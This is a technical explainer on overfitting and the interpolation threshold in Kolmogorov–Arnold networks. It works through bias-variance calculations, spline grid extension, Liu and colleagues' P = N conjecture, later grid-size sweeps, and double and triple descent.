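# The interpolation threshold and overfitting in learned function approximators: when larger grids hurt generalisation

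## Fitting functions with grids: the background

A function approximator is a model that estimates an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. For example, a laboratory might measure an alloy's strength at forty temperatures, then fit a curve to estimate its strength at every temperature in between. Most approximators have an adjustable size, such as the degree of a polynomial or the number of units in a neural network. A larger model can fit its examples more closely, and the interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a given training procedure fits all of them exactly. Overfitting is an older and looser term for fitting the examples so closely that predictions for new inputs get worse.

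Some models are built on a grid, and the natural way to enlarge them is to divide the input range into smaller pieces. A finer grid can represent the true function more accurately, but the trained model may predict worse. These two effects have different causes, and statisticians separate them with a short calculation.

### Training error, test error and noise

Let N be the number of training examples, each a pair of an input x and an output y. The standard assumption is that y = f(x) + ε, where f is the function to recover and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ² that does not depend on x. The noise includes measurement error and any influence on y that x leaves out. Training adjusts the model's P parameters to bring its prediction, f̂(x), close to y on the examples. For numerical outputs, the usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error, the average of (y − f̂(x))².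 Its square root, the RMSE, has the same units as y.

Training error is this average over the N examples used to fit the model. Test error is the average over fresh examples from the same source, and is the one that matters to anyone using the model. Training error is usually lower because training chooses parameters that make it small.

The simplest grid method divides the input range into regions and fits one constant in each, producing a step function. The best constant is the average of the outputs in its region. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James et al., 2021) presents step functions as a first move beyond straight lines. A coarse grid averages many examples per step, so the noise mostly cancels, but a few wide steps follow a sloping function badly. A fine grid follows the slope well, but each step averages only a handful of noisy outputs, so less of the noise cancels.

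Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the general form of this trade. Fix an input x and imagine drawing the training set again and again, fitting the model each time. Write E for the average over those draws and over the noise in the fresh example. Then the expected squared test error at x is

σ² + (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²].

The first term is the noise in the fresh example, which no model can predict. The second is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the true value and the average prediction. The third is the variance, which measures how far the prediction moves from one training set to another. The formula follows from splitting the error y − f̂(x) into three parts: ε, f(x) − E[f̂(x)], and E[f̂(x)] − f̂(x). Squaring their sum produces three squares and some cross terms. The cross terms average to zero because ε has mean zero and is independent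 of the training set, and because the deviation of f̂(x) from its average also has mean zero.

For step functions the terms are easy to work out. Take f(x) = x between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.1, and N = 1,000 examples spread evenly over a grid of G equal intervals. The squared bias averages 1/(12G²) and the variance is σ²G/N, which gives these expected squared errors:

| G | Squared bias | Variance | Test error | Training error |
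|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00333 | 0.00005 | 0.0134 | 0.0133 |
| 25 | 0.00013 | 0.00025 | 0.0104 | 0.0099 |
| 250 | under 0.00001 | 0.00250 | 0.0125 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | under 0.00001 | 0.01000 | 0.0200 | 0 |

In the table, training error keeps falling as the grid gets finer. At G = 1,000, each interval holds one example, the fit passes through every example, and the test error is twice the noise. Test error is lowest at a much coarser grid.

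Textbooks generalised this pattern. In the standard illustration, which R4DS's *2.2 Assessing Model Accuracy* reproduces, the data come from a known curve and the fits range from a straight line to a very wiggly one. As flexibility grows, training error falls steadily while test error follows a U shape. The best model is at the bottom of the U, with models that are too rigid to its left and too flexible to its right.

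The decomposition is an identity that holds for any model with squared error. The U-shaped error curve also requires variance to keep rising as the model grows, which the algebra does not guarantee. Variance does not require noise. If σ is zero, the first term disappears, but a different sample of inputs can still lead to a different fitted function, so a model fitted to clean data can overfit in this wider sense.

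### Splines: smooth curves on a grid

A step function jumps at every boundary. A spline of degree k avoids these jumps by using a polynomial of degree k on each of the G intervals and making neighbouring polynomials match in value and in their first k − 1 derivatives at the boundaries, which are called knots. Cubic splines (k = 3) look smooth.

The smoothness conditions determine how many free parameters a spline has. A cubic has four coefficients, so G separate cubics would have 4G. At each of the G − 1 interior knots, the two adjoining cubics must have the same value, slope and second derivative. Each of these three conditions removes one free parameter, which leaves 4G − 3(G − 1) = G + 3. The same count for degree k gives G + k.

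In practice, programs store a spline as a weighted sum of B-splines, which are fixed bump-shaped functions. The bumps have identical shapes and overlap along the x-axis. Each spans k + 1 neighbouring intervals, is exactly zero everywhere else, and has one adjustable coefficient that sets its height. There are G + k B-splines because some extend past the ends of the range.

Changing one coefficient therefore alters the curve only beneath one hill. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, list this local control as one reason B-splines are popular. It is a drawback when data are scarce, because in a simple one-variable fit only the examples beneath a hill directly affect its coefficient. As the grid gets finer, the hills get narrower, until some have hardly any examples under them.

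### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Splines work well in one dimension but scale badly to more. A full grid with 100 intervals along each axis has 10,000 cells for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A theorem from the 1950s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold suggests a way around it. The theorem shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from continuous one-variable functions and addition. For two inputs, this takes ten inner functions, summed in pairs, and five outer functions, which are applied to those sums and then added together. But the one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and for decades most researchers regarded the theorem as useless for machine learning.

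In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the layout but gave up the guarantee of exactness. Their Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, can have any number of layers and nodes. Each connection applies a trainable spline, and each node adds its inputs. For example, a KAN can represent the function exp(sin(πx) + y²) with three connections. The first two turn x into sin(πx) and y into y², a node adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. Splines only approximate these curves, but each curve is a smooth function of one variable, which is the case splines handle best.

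The shape of such a network is written as a list with one number per layer of nodes. The three-connection example has shape [2,1,1], with two inputs, one hidden node and one output. A [2,5,1] network has five hidden nodes, so it has 2 × 5 connections into the hidden layer and 5 × 1 out of it, 15 in all. This is also the theorem's layout for two inputs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of coefficients per connection as G + k, so with cubic splines P = 15(G + 3). A grid of 3 intervals gives 90 coefficients and a grid of 100 gives 1,545. The original implementation also adds a fixed smooth curve to each spline and scales the two parts with one trainable weight each, which raises the total by 30.

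The ordinary neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), reverses the KAN's order of operations. Each node forms a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the result through a fixed curve that is the same throughout the network. Noorizadegan and colleagues sum up the difference as "mix → activate" for the MLP and "activate → mix" for the KAN. An MLP with two inputs, five hidden units and one output has 21 parameters, counting the constant that each node adds to its sum. An MLP has no grid to refine, so an engineer enlarges it by adding units or layers, and normally trains the new network from scratch.

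Liu and colleagues treat a KAN's width and depth as the means of learning how variables combine, and its grid as the means of learning each one-variable curve accurately. With one input, one output and no hidden layer, a KAN built purely from B-splines is a spline whose output is linear in its coefficients, so ordinary least squares can fit it. With hidden layers, the output of one spline becomes the input of another, and the KAN's output is no longer linear in the coefficients. Training then has to proceed by repeated small adjustments, with no guarantee of reaching the best fit.

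### Why a finer grid lowers approximation error

Approximation error is the error of the best function a model can represent, so more data cannot reduce it. For splines, it shrinks quickly as the grid gets finer. On an interval of width h, a polynomial of degree k can match a smooth function with an error of order h^(k+1), as in a Taylor expansion. Since h is proportional to 1/G, the error is of order G^−(k+1).

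Liu and colleagues extended this to whole networks. Suppose the target function has an exact KAN representation in which every one-variable function has k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then splines on G intervals exist for which the largest error anywhere in the domain is at most

C × G^−(k+1),

where C depends on the target and its representation but not on G. The proof replaces the exact functions with splines one layer at a time, bounds the error from each replacement, and adds the errors up. For cubic splines the exponent is −4, so doubling G cuts the bound by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, and a grid ten times finer cuts it by 10,000. In terms of squared error, one doubling is worth a factor of 256.

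(The literature is untidy about the word "order". Liu and colleagues call a cubic spline order 3, and other authors, following an older convention, call it order 4. Here k is always the degree.)

A falling bound does not prove that the error itself falls at each refinement. That requires nested grids, in which the finer grid keeps every knot of the coarser one. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (Southworth, Actor and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the grids are nested, the finer network can reproduce the coarser one exactly. The best available fit therefore cannot get worse, and it will normally improve. Halving every interval produces nested grids, but going from three equal intervals to five does not, because the new grid lacks the old interior knots at one third and two thirds. In that case, we can rely only on the general trend of the bound.

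How closely a KAN follows the predicted rate in practice depends first on the target function. The fast rate applies to targets that break up into smooth one-variable functions. Liu and colleagues spoke of beating the curse of dimensionality because the number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, but Ni and colleagues proved that this cannot hold for smooth functions in general. To reach a fixed, sufficiently fine accuracy on every function in a standard smoothness class, a spline-based KAN needs a number of coefficients that grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. Even on a target that does break up this way, exp(sin(πx) + y²), Liu and colleagues measured a test RMSE that fell roughly as G⁻³ for a [2,1,1] network. A few points had much larger errors than the rest, probably because of boundary effects, and the rate came closer to G⁻⁴ when the median squared error was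 used instead of the mean.

The theorem guarantees that good splines exist, but training also has to find them. Southworth and colleagues fitted a [2,5,1] KAN to a non-smooth function of two variables, using the same amount of computation for each approach and averaging over five random starts. A coarse network with 55 parameters reached a mean squared error of 0.0017. A fine network with 230 parameters, trained directly, reached 0.0025, although its best possible fit was at least as good as the coarse network's. Training the coarse network first and refining it in stages reduced the error to about 0.00004, so the fine grid had capacity that direct training had not used with the same computation.

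Another limit of the approximation bound is that it does not depend on N, the number of examples. It describes the best spline coefficients, but these have to be estimated from finitely many examples, which introduces estimation error. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, bound the expected squared error of a fitted KAN by the sum of an approximation term, which falls as the number of knots grows, and an estimation term, which rises with the number of knots and falls with N. The two terms correspond roughly to squared bias and variance. Doubling an already fine grid shrinks the approximation term but nearly doubles the number of coefficients to estimate from the same N examples.

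## The case of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: finer grids, then higher test error

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on 1,000 examples and refined its spline grids in stages, from 3 intervals to 1,000. Training error fell at every refinement except the last, while test error fell for the first few refinements and then rose. They conjectured that test error is lowest where the number of parameters equals the number of examples (P = N), and the grid size they calculated from this was close to the best one they observed. The grid sizes they tried were far apart, however, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks.

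### Grid extension, step by step

The experiment used grid extension, which enlarges a KAN without going back to random coefficients. Take one connection that carries a cubic spline on 3 intervals, and therefore has six coefficients cᵢ. Moving it to 5 intervals takes four steps:

1. Divide the same input range into 5 intervals and construct the eight B-splines B′ⱼ that belong to the new grid.
2. Run the training inputs through the network, note the values x that arrive at this connection, and evaluate the old spline at each of them.
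3. Choose the eight new coefficients c′ⱼ that minimise the sum, over those values, of (Σⱼ c′ⱼB′ⱼ(x) − Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x))².
4. Do the same for every other connection, each on its own, and then resume training with all the new coefficients free to change.

The third step is an ordinary least-squares problem, which standard linear algebra solves directly. The refit uses the old curve as its target and does not use the outputs y, so it adds no information about the target function. Immediately after a successful refit, the network's predictions are almost unchanged. Any improvement comes from the training that follows, when the finer splines can take shapes the coarser ones could not.

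Grid extension is easily confused with the grid update, which changes a grid's range but not its number of intervals. Hidden splines need grid updates because their inputs come from other splines, and the range of those inputs shifts during training. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a grid with G = 5 initially covers −1 to 1, with knots 0.4 apart. If the inputs spread out to between −3 and 3, the program stretches the grid to match, and the knots end up 1.2 apart. The grid can therefore become coarser during training even though G stays the same.

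Staged refinement is still in use. *A Dynamic Framework for Grid Adaptation in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) increases the grid size G from 3 to 6, 9 and then 12, moving the knots at each extension. It compares two rules for placing the knots, one based on the inputs and the other on the curvature of the function.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] network, which has 15 connections, on exp(sin(πx) + y²), a function that three connections can represent exactly. The outputs were calculated from the formula, so there was no noise to fit, and any overfitting had to occur in the gaps between the 1,000 sampled points.

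They optimised with L-BFGS, which chooses its steps using the curvature of the training objective, estimated from recent gradients. They extended the grid every 200 steps, training at nine grid sizes for 1,800 steps in total. The table compares the number of spline coefficients at each stage with the 1,000 examples.

| G | Coefficients, 15(G + 3) | Coefficients per example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 0.09 |
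| 5 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 195 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 345 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 795 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1,545 | 1.55 |
| 200 | 3,045 | 3.05 |
| 500 | 7,545 | 7.55 |
| 1,000 | 15,045 | 15.05 |

The training RMSE dropped suddenly after each grid extension, then levelled off until the next. The exception was G = 1,000, where training stopped making progress and became much slower. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a badly shaped training objective. The test RMSE was U-shaped as a function of grid size, with its minimum at about G = 50, which they interpreted as the bias-variance trade-off.

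Some of the same researchers later offered a reason why KANs are prone to this. Ordinary neural networks tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function first and the rapid wiggles much later. This tendency, known as spectral bias, limits overfitting. In *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2025) analysed a single-layer KAN and found little spectral bias. Apart from a fixed number of exceptional directions, gradient descent fits all patterns in the coefficients at comparable speeds, however fine the grid. The grid size also limits how rapid a wiggle one layer can represent, so a finer grid allows faster wiggles, which training fits without much delay. They add that making the grid coarser reduces overfitting. Their proof covers only one layer and a training objective averaged over the whole input range, so for a [2,5,1] network and 1,000 points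 the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

The design also confounds grid size with training length. Each grid starts from the fit of the previous one, so the network at G = 500 had trained for 1,600 steps and the network at G = 50 for only 1,000. Some of the rise in test error could come from the longer training. A control run that stayed at G = 50 for the remaining 800 steps would separate the two effects.

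### The conjecture and its arithmetic

Liu and colleagues took the interpolation threshold to be the point where the number of parameters equals the number of training points, and conjectured that test loss is lowest there. They counted G parameters for each of the network's 15 connections. With 1,000 training points, this puts the threshold at G ≈ 67, which they said roughly agreed with the observed value of about 50.

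The count of 15G is an approximation for fine grids. Counting all G + 3 coefficients per connection gives 15(G + 3) = 1,000, or G ≈ 64. Including the two scale weights per connection gives 15(G + 5) = 1,000, or G ≈ 62. These corrections bring the prediction slightly closer to the observation, but they are small compared with the gaps between grid sizes in the schedule.

The grid schedule went from 20 to 50 to 100. If test error has a single minimum and 50 was the best grid tested, the true minimum could lie anywhere between 20 and 100, which corresponds to between about a third of N and one and a half times N parameters. The experiment therefore does not distinguish an optimum at 50 from one at 35 or 67. It supports the looser claim that the best grid for this network had a number of parameters of the same order as N.

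Training error also casts doubt on calling P = N the threshold. It kept falling at G = 100, 200 and 500, so it had not reached zero when the parameter count passed 1,000. A network with as many parameters as examples may be able to fit them all, but training still has to find that fit.

### The same target with three connections

The conjecture also predicts that the best grid for a [2,1,1] network will be about five times finer than before. This network has 3 connections, so P = N should occur at G ≈ 333, or 330 with the extra coefficients counted.

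Liu and colleagues also trained this network. It reached a lower test error than the [2,5,1] network, with a cleaner staircase, and its test error began rising at a finer grid. That shift is in the expected direction, but the nearest grid sizes on the schedule are 200 and 500, so the turning point is even less certain than in the first case. The shift also doesn't show that the turn occurs at P = N specifically. If the best grid always had half as many parameters as examples, it would also become about five times finer when the number of connections fell from 15 to 3.

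The error is lower simply because the small network has exactly the structure of the target. In practice nobody knows that structure in advance, so Liu and colleagues start with a [2,5,1] network and add a penalty that favours a few active connections over many. On this target, four of the five hidden nodes turned out to be useless, and removing them left the [2,1,1] network. This pruning reduces the number of parameters without making the grid coarser.

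The documentation for pykan, the authors' software library, reports errors for two later runs of the small network, in successive versions of a tutorial called *Example 1*. The earlier run trained for 50 steps per grid and the later one for 200. mlsquare's walkthrough of the same example shows that the library's default dataset has 1,000 training points. The errors below are RMSEs in millionths.

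| G | Coefficients | Earlier run, training | Earlier run, test | Later run, training | Later run, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | – | – | 14,600 | 15,300 |
| 5 | 24 | 6,730 | 6,620 | – | – |
| 10 | 39 | 432 | 415 | 284 | 329 |
| 20 | 69 | 45.9 | 45.1 | 42.1 | 40.4 |
| 50 | 159 | 4.19 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 309 | 1.62 | 8.17 | 164 | 1,740 |

In the earlier run, test error was still falling at G = 100, though by less with each refinement. The network then had 309 coefficients for 1,000 examples. A gap between training and test error had opened by G = 50, long before P = N, and at G = 100 the test error was five times the training error.

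In the later run, test error rose 140-fold between G = 50 and G = 100, at less than a third of the threshold, and training error rose about 16-fold. The two grids are nested, so if the range stays the same, the finer network can fit the training examples at least as well as the coarser one. The refit or the training after it must therefore have gone wrong. According to a note in the later version of *Example 1*, the results had become worse than in the first release, and the suspected cause was a change to the routine that computes spline coefficients from a curve. When test error jumps after a refinement, training error is worth checking first, because if both have risen, the grid's extra flexibility is probably not the cause.

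In the version of the KAN paper published in 2025, Liu and colleagues also fitted a function of four variables with 3,000 training samples, using grids of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 intervals and 50 L-BFGS steps on each. A [4,9,1] network learned wildly oscillating curves on some connections and began to overfit at the larger grids. With 45 connections, it had only 2,385 coefficients even at G = 50, and P would have equalled N only at G ≈ 64. A deeper [4,2,1,1] network, whose layout suits the target, learned smooth curves on the same grids and showed only a small gap between training and test error. The overfitting therefore began before P reached N, and it depended on the network's layout as well as its grid. This does not refute the conjecture, because test error can still be falling while the gap widens.

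### Grid sweeps in later work

Other researchers have since varied G on their own problems, usually to choose a setting for some other purpose. In *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, Karia, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) wanted to use KANs as surrogates (learned substitutes) for models that take a lot of computation, so that a solver could find the KAN's lowest output with a guarantee. They trained networks with two hidden nodes on two standard test functions, "peaks" with two inputs and Rosenbrock's function with three, five and ten inputs. The test RMSEs were as follows.

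| G | Peaks, 2 inputs | Rosenbrock, 3 inputs | Rosenbrock, 5 inputs | Rosenbrock, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.00130 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 0.00119 | 0.320 | 0.373 |
| 9 | 0.368 | 0.00120 | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.00120 | 0.319 | 0.374 |
| 15 | 0.649 | 0.00121 | 0.318 | 0.373 |
| 18 | 0.542 | 0.00121 | 0.317 | 0.373 |
| 21 | 0.358 | 0.00122 | 0.319 | 0.370 |
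| 24 | 0.295 | 0.00123 | 0.323 | 0.397 |
| 27 | 0.486 | 0.00123 | 0.349 | 0.416 |

Karia and colleagues report that the errors in the table fall and then rise, as in the original experiment, except for the peaks function. Its error nearly doubles between G = 12 and G = 15, drops to its lowest value at G = 24 and rises sharply again at G = 27. They suggest that randomness in training is responsible, which is likely, because each figure comes from a single trained network. The Rosenbrock columns are steadier, but the changes are small. With three inputs, the error rises about 3% from its minimum. With five and ten inputs, it hardly changes until the last two grids, then ends 10% and 12% above its minimum, respectively.

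The number of hidden nodes limited these networks more than the grid did. With five inputs and a fixed grid, increasing the hidden nodes from two to five cut the test RMSE from 0.320 to 0.00012, whereas the two-node network stayed at or above 0.317 on every grid. Karia and colleagues compared grid size with solving time and did not relate their minima to N. Their sweep is therefore evidence of mild overfitting on fine grids, but it does not test the conjecture.

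The second sweep comes from a study of classification when one class is rare, Yadav and Vijay's *Are Kolmogorov Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2026). They tested five grid sizes from 3 to 12, with five random seeds each, on two biological datasets, ecoli3 (336 examples) and yeast5 (1,484 examples). They trained on both the original data and a resampled version, which adds synthetic examples of the rare class and removes some ambiguous pairs. They measured performance by the G-mean, which multiplies the share of rare examples classified correctly by the share of common examples classified correctly, then takes the square root. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that misses a whole class scores 0.

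| Dataset and treatment | Parameters, G = 3 to G = 12 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|
| ecoli3, original | 1,700 to 3,000 | 0.82 at G = 3, 0.84 at 7, 0.92 at 9, 0.75 at 12 |
| ecoli3, resampled | 1,000 to 1,800 | 0.88 to 0.95 throughout |
| yeast5, original | 1,550 to 2,650 | 0.67 at G = 9, over 0.15 higher at the grids on either side |
| yeast5, resampled | 360 to 625 | 0.94 at G = 3 but varying widely by seed, about 0.81 from 7 |

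Yadav and Vijay attribute the collapses to the local reach of B-splines, since on a fine grid many basis functions have no rare example within their range. This explanation fits the steadier results on ecoli3 after resampling. They also call the peak at G = 9 on ecoli3 a sign of memorised training data. This is less convincing, because memorising the training examples would not by itself raise the score on held-out ones. Chance is a simpler explanation. The dataset has about 35 rare examples, so a held-out fifth contains seven. A classifier that gets every common example right and misses one, two or three of the seven scores about 0.93, 0.85 or 0.76, and these scores span nearly the whole range of the sweep. Training settings mattered at least as much as the grid. In the study's main comparison, a shallower network with different settings scored zero at G = 7 on the original ecoli3 data,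 against 0.84 in the sweep.

On the original data, both networks already had more parameters than examples at G = 3, and refining the grid moved them further from P = N. The resampled yeast5 network had fewer parameters than examples at every grid size. None of the sweeps therefore crossed P = N, the point that the conjecture is about.

In the third study, the grid with the best fit had the largest extrapolation error. Jacob, Howard and Stinis (2025), in *Bridging Quantum and Classical Computing for Partial Differential Equations*, built a surrogate for the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a wave steepens as it travels. They trained one KAN on a crude solution from an emulated quantum computer, then trained further KANs on accurate solutions to correct the first one's output. The accurate solutions covered only the first half of the time span, up to t = 0.25, so the model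 had to extrapolate over the second half. The errors are relative to the size of the true solution.

| G | Error in the training period | Error after it | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0072 | 0.1446 | 0.0974 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.1159 | 0.0780 |
| 7 | 0.0018 | 0.1911 | 0.1285 |

The finest grid, G = 7, had the lowest error in the training period and the highest after it. Jacob and colleagues describe this as a bias–variance trade-off. Their test is harder than the usual test of generalisation because the later times do not come from the same distribution as the training data, and a spline may be accurate where it had examples but inaccurate outside that range. In the same study, a penalty on the nonlinear part of the correction lowered the extrapolation error from 0.116 to 0.091 with the grid fixed at G = 5. These results are not enough to locate an interpolation threshold, because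 they cover only three grid sizes and include no count of training examples to compare with the number of parameters.

### Lowest error or highest?

Of these sweeps, only the original experiment clearly bears on the conjecture, because Liu and colleagues knew N and used grids that ran from well below P = N to well above it. The later sweeps found that fine grids can overfit with a few hundred or a few thousand parameters, on either side of P = N. Practitioners need to know this, but it is weak evidence about what happens at the threshold.

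Liu and colleagues expect test error to be lowest at the interpolation threshold, where P = N. Research on double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows, predicts the peak at the same place. The step functions in the earlier worked example are consistent with a peak, since test error among the grids listed there was highest at G = 1,000, where P = N. However, the KAN had clean data and is a different kind of model, so this comparison alone cannot show which prediction holds for it. The KAN's own test error curve cannot show this either, because the predicted threshold, at G ≈ 64, falls between the measurements at 50 and 100, which could have missed a dip or a narrow peak.

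## What the interpolation threshold is

Liu and colleagues placed the interpolation threshold where the number of parameters, P, equals the number of training examples, N, so 1,000 examples give a threshold of 1,000 parameters. This is exact for linear regression with independent features. In other models, including KANs, training error may reach zero well above or well below P = N, so a claim about test error "at the threshold" depends on whether the threshold is defined by parameter count or by zero training error.

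Researchers define the interpolation threshold in three ways. The counting rule compares the number of parameters, P, with the number of training examples, N. The zero-error definition places the threshold at the smallest model that a given training procedure can fit exactly to its training set. Effective model complexity is the largest number of examples that a fixed training procedure can fit.

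### Counting equations

Many simple models, including polynomials and single splines, predict w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Pφ_P(x) for an input x. The φs are fixed functions called features, and training chooses the weights w. Fitting one example exactly imposes one linear equation on the weights, so fitting N examples exactly means solving N equations in P unknowns. The feature matrix holds the coefficients of these equations, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Its rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows, which can't exceed N or P.

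If the rank is N, some choice of weights gives zero training error whatever the outputs are, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes. This requires P ≥ N. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, set out what happens when the rank is as high as it can be:

- With P < N, there is a single best set of weights, and it usually leaves some training error.
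- With P = N, exactly one set of weights fits, and it fits every example.
- With P > N, infinitely many sets of weights fit every example. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

So exact fits become possible at P = N, and just beyond it the best fit is no longer unique. Some researchers define the threshold by whether the best fit is unique. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for networks whose hidden units square their inputs, the threshold is both the largest number of noisy examples the network can fit exactly and the point at which the training objective comes to have a single minimum. This threshold appears to coincide with the peak in test squared error.

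The counting rule assumes arbitrary or noisy outputs. If the outputs are an exact linear function of two features, a model with two weights can fit a million examples. A dataset has no interpolation threshold if two of its examples have the same input but different outputs, because no function can fit both.

### Splines: an example for every hill

Full rank depends on where the examples lie, and grid models often lack it. For example, a spline of degree 1, which is a chain of straight segments, has G + k = 4 coefficients on three equal intervals between 0 and 1. These set the heights of triangular B-splines centred on 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With four examples, at x = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, P = N, but the middle interval contains no examples. The table gives the value of each B-spline at each example.

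| x | Hill at 0 | Hill at 1/3 | Hill at 2/3 | Hill at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

On the left, there are three equations and two unknowns. One straight segment can pass through all three points only if they lie on a line. If their outputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, they don't, and the least-squares segment misses them by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05.

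On the right, one equation has two unknowns. If the output at 0.9 is 1, the coefficients only have to satisfy 0.3c₃ + 0.7c₄ = 1. Setting both to 1 works, and so does c₃ = −6 with c₄ = 4. Both choices give the same training error, but the curve's height at x = 2/3 is 1 with the first and −6 with the second.

Moving the example at 0.3 to 0.5 fixes both problems. Moving it to 0.8 would also fix them, because the two right-hand hills would then have two examples in total, even though the middle interval would still be empty. An empty interval is therefore harmless if the hills that cross it have enough examples elsewhere.

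The general rule is the Schoenberg–Whitney condition. When P = N, exactly one spline passes through any given outputs if and only if each B-spline is above zero at the example with the same number, counting both from left to right. Floater (2022), in *The Schoenberg-Whitney theorem and total positivity*, proves both directions. One proof is the argument just given, in which the third B-spline is zero at the third example, so the first three equations contain only two unknowns. For the other, Floater adds knots one at a time until each example has a B-spline to itself.

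When there are more coefficients than examples, it is enough that some N of the B-splines, taken in order, match the examples in this way. Tang and Zhao (2026), in *A note on the rectangular Schoenberg–Whitney theorem for clamped B-splines*, state the same requirement in terms of knots: it must be possible to delete P − N interior knots and leave a spline that meets the condition for P = N. They found a false inequality in a 2008 proof of this result while trying to formalise it in the proof-checking language Lean, and supplied a new proof. For the four examples in the table, the coarsest equal grid that can fit any set of outputs has G = 4, so the threshold is at five parameters instead of four.

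Randomly placed data can push the interpolation threshold much further. The step functions in the first worked example reached zero training error at G = N = 1,000 because each interval held one example. If the inputs fall at random, about 368 of the 1,000 intervals are empty, and many others hold two or more examples with different outputs. G must reach about 720,000 before there is an even chance that no two examples share an interval. Crowding is less of a problem for smoother splines, because a cubic can pass through four points in one interval if the neighbouring intervals aren't crowded as well.

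The condition applies to one spline with known inputs. In a KAN with hidden layers, the inputs to the later splines change during training, so we can't use the condition to predict whether the whole network will interpolate. It is still useful for the refit in grid extension, which fits each connection's spline separately. At G = 1,000, a cubic spline has 1,003 coefficients and only 1,000 values to match, so those values can't determine all the coefficients.

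### Redundant parameters and several outputs

Duplicating each of a model's 100 features gives it 200 weights but doesn't let it represent any new functions. The feature matrix still has at most 100 independent columns, so the threshold stays at N = 100. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, show that this kind of redundancy can put the threshold of a linear regression at any parameter count. They therefore count rank instead of parameters, and for a neural network they use the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. The threshold is where the limit on this rank changes from the number of parameters, in small networks, to the amount of data, in large ones.

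KANs also have redundant parameters. The B-splines on a connection add up to 1 everywhere, so a constant can move from one spline entering a node to another without changing the node's output. In the [2,5,1] network, this makes one coefficient redundant at each hidden node and four at the output, nine in all. The 15 weights that scale the splines are redundant too, because rescaling the coefficients has the same effect. Subtracting these 24 parameters from the fullest count gives 15(G + 5) − 24 = 1,000, or G ≈ 63. The earlier estimates ran from 62 to 67, so these corrections make little difference to the conjecture.

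The number of outputs matters much more. A network with K outputs must match K numbers for each example, which gives KN equations for N examples under squared error. Singh and colleagues derive a threshold of P ≈ KN from this, since KN is the rank of the Hessian once the network has more than enough parameters. Their small networks' test loss peaked near that point on MNIST-1D, a shrunken version of a standard handwritten-digit dataset. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) puts the predicted threshold for the same dataset at about 40,000 parameters, ten times the number of examples. In plain linear regression the factor K cancels, because each output has its own set of weights. Liu and colleagues' networks had a single output, so their KN equals N.

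Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct class. Test loss then peaks at P ≈ N, without the factor K. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* places the threshold between 46,915 and 55,716 parameters.

The rank argument alone does not predict this, because the K probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves K − 1 free numbers per example and suggests a threshold at (K − 1)N. Singh and colleagues point out that as the fit becomes exact, the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the whole Hessian shrinks to zero. They observed this collapse at P ≈ N but left open why it happens there and not in much larger networks.

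### Linear networks and the two peaks of triple descent

If every node in a network only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the whole network computes a single weighted sum of the original inputs. With D inputs, such a network may have thousands of parameters, but only D of them are independent, so its threshold is at N = D. In networks with nonlinear activations, the threshold does not depend on D and occurs where N is of the same order as P.

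d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, investigated networks between these extremes by varying N and P separately. One of their models was a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, which makes it a linear regression on P random features. The other was an ordinary three-layer network with 196 inputs, which learned to imitate the noisy outputs of a second network.

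The test squared error of the random-feature model peaked along the line N = P when the noise was weaker than the signal. A second peak appeared at N = D when the noise had five times the variance of the signal, and the trained networks showed the same pattern. d'Ascoli and colleagues named this pattern triple descent, although the error usually does not fall before the first peak.

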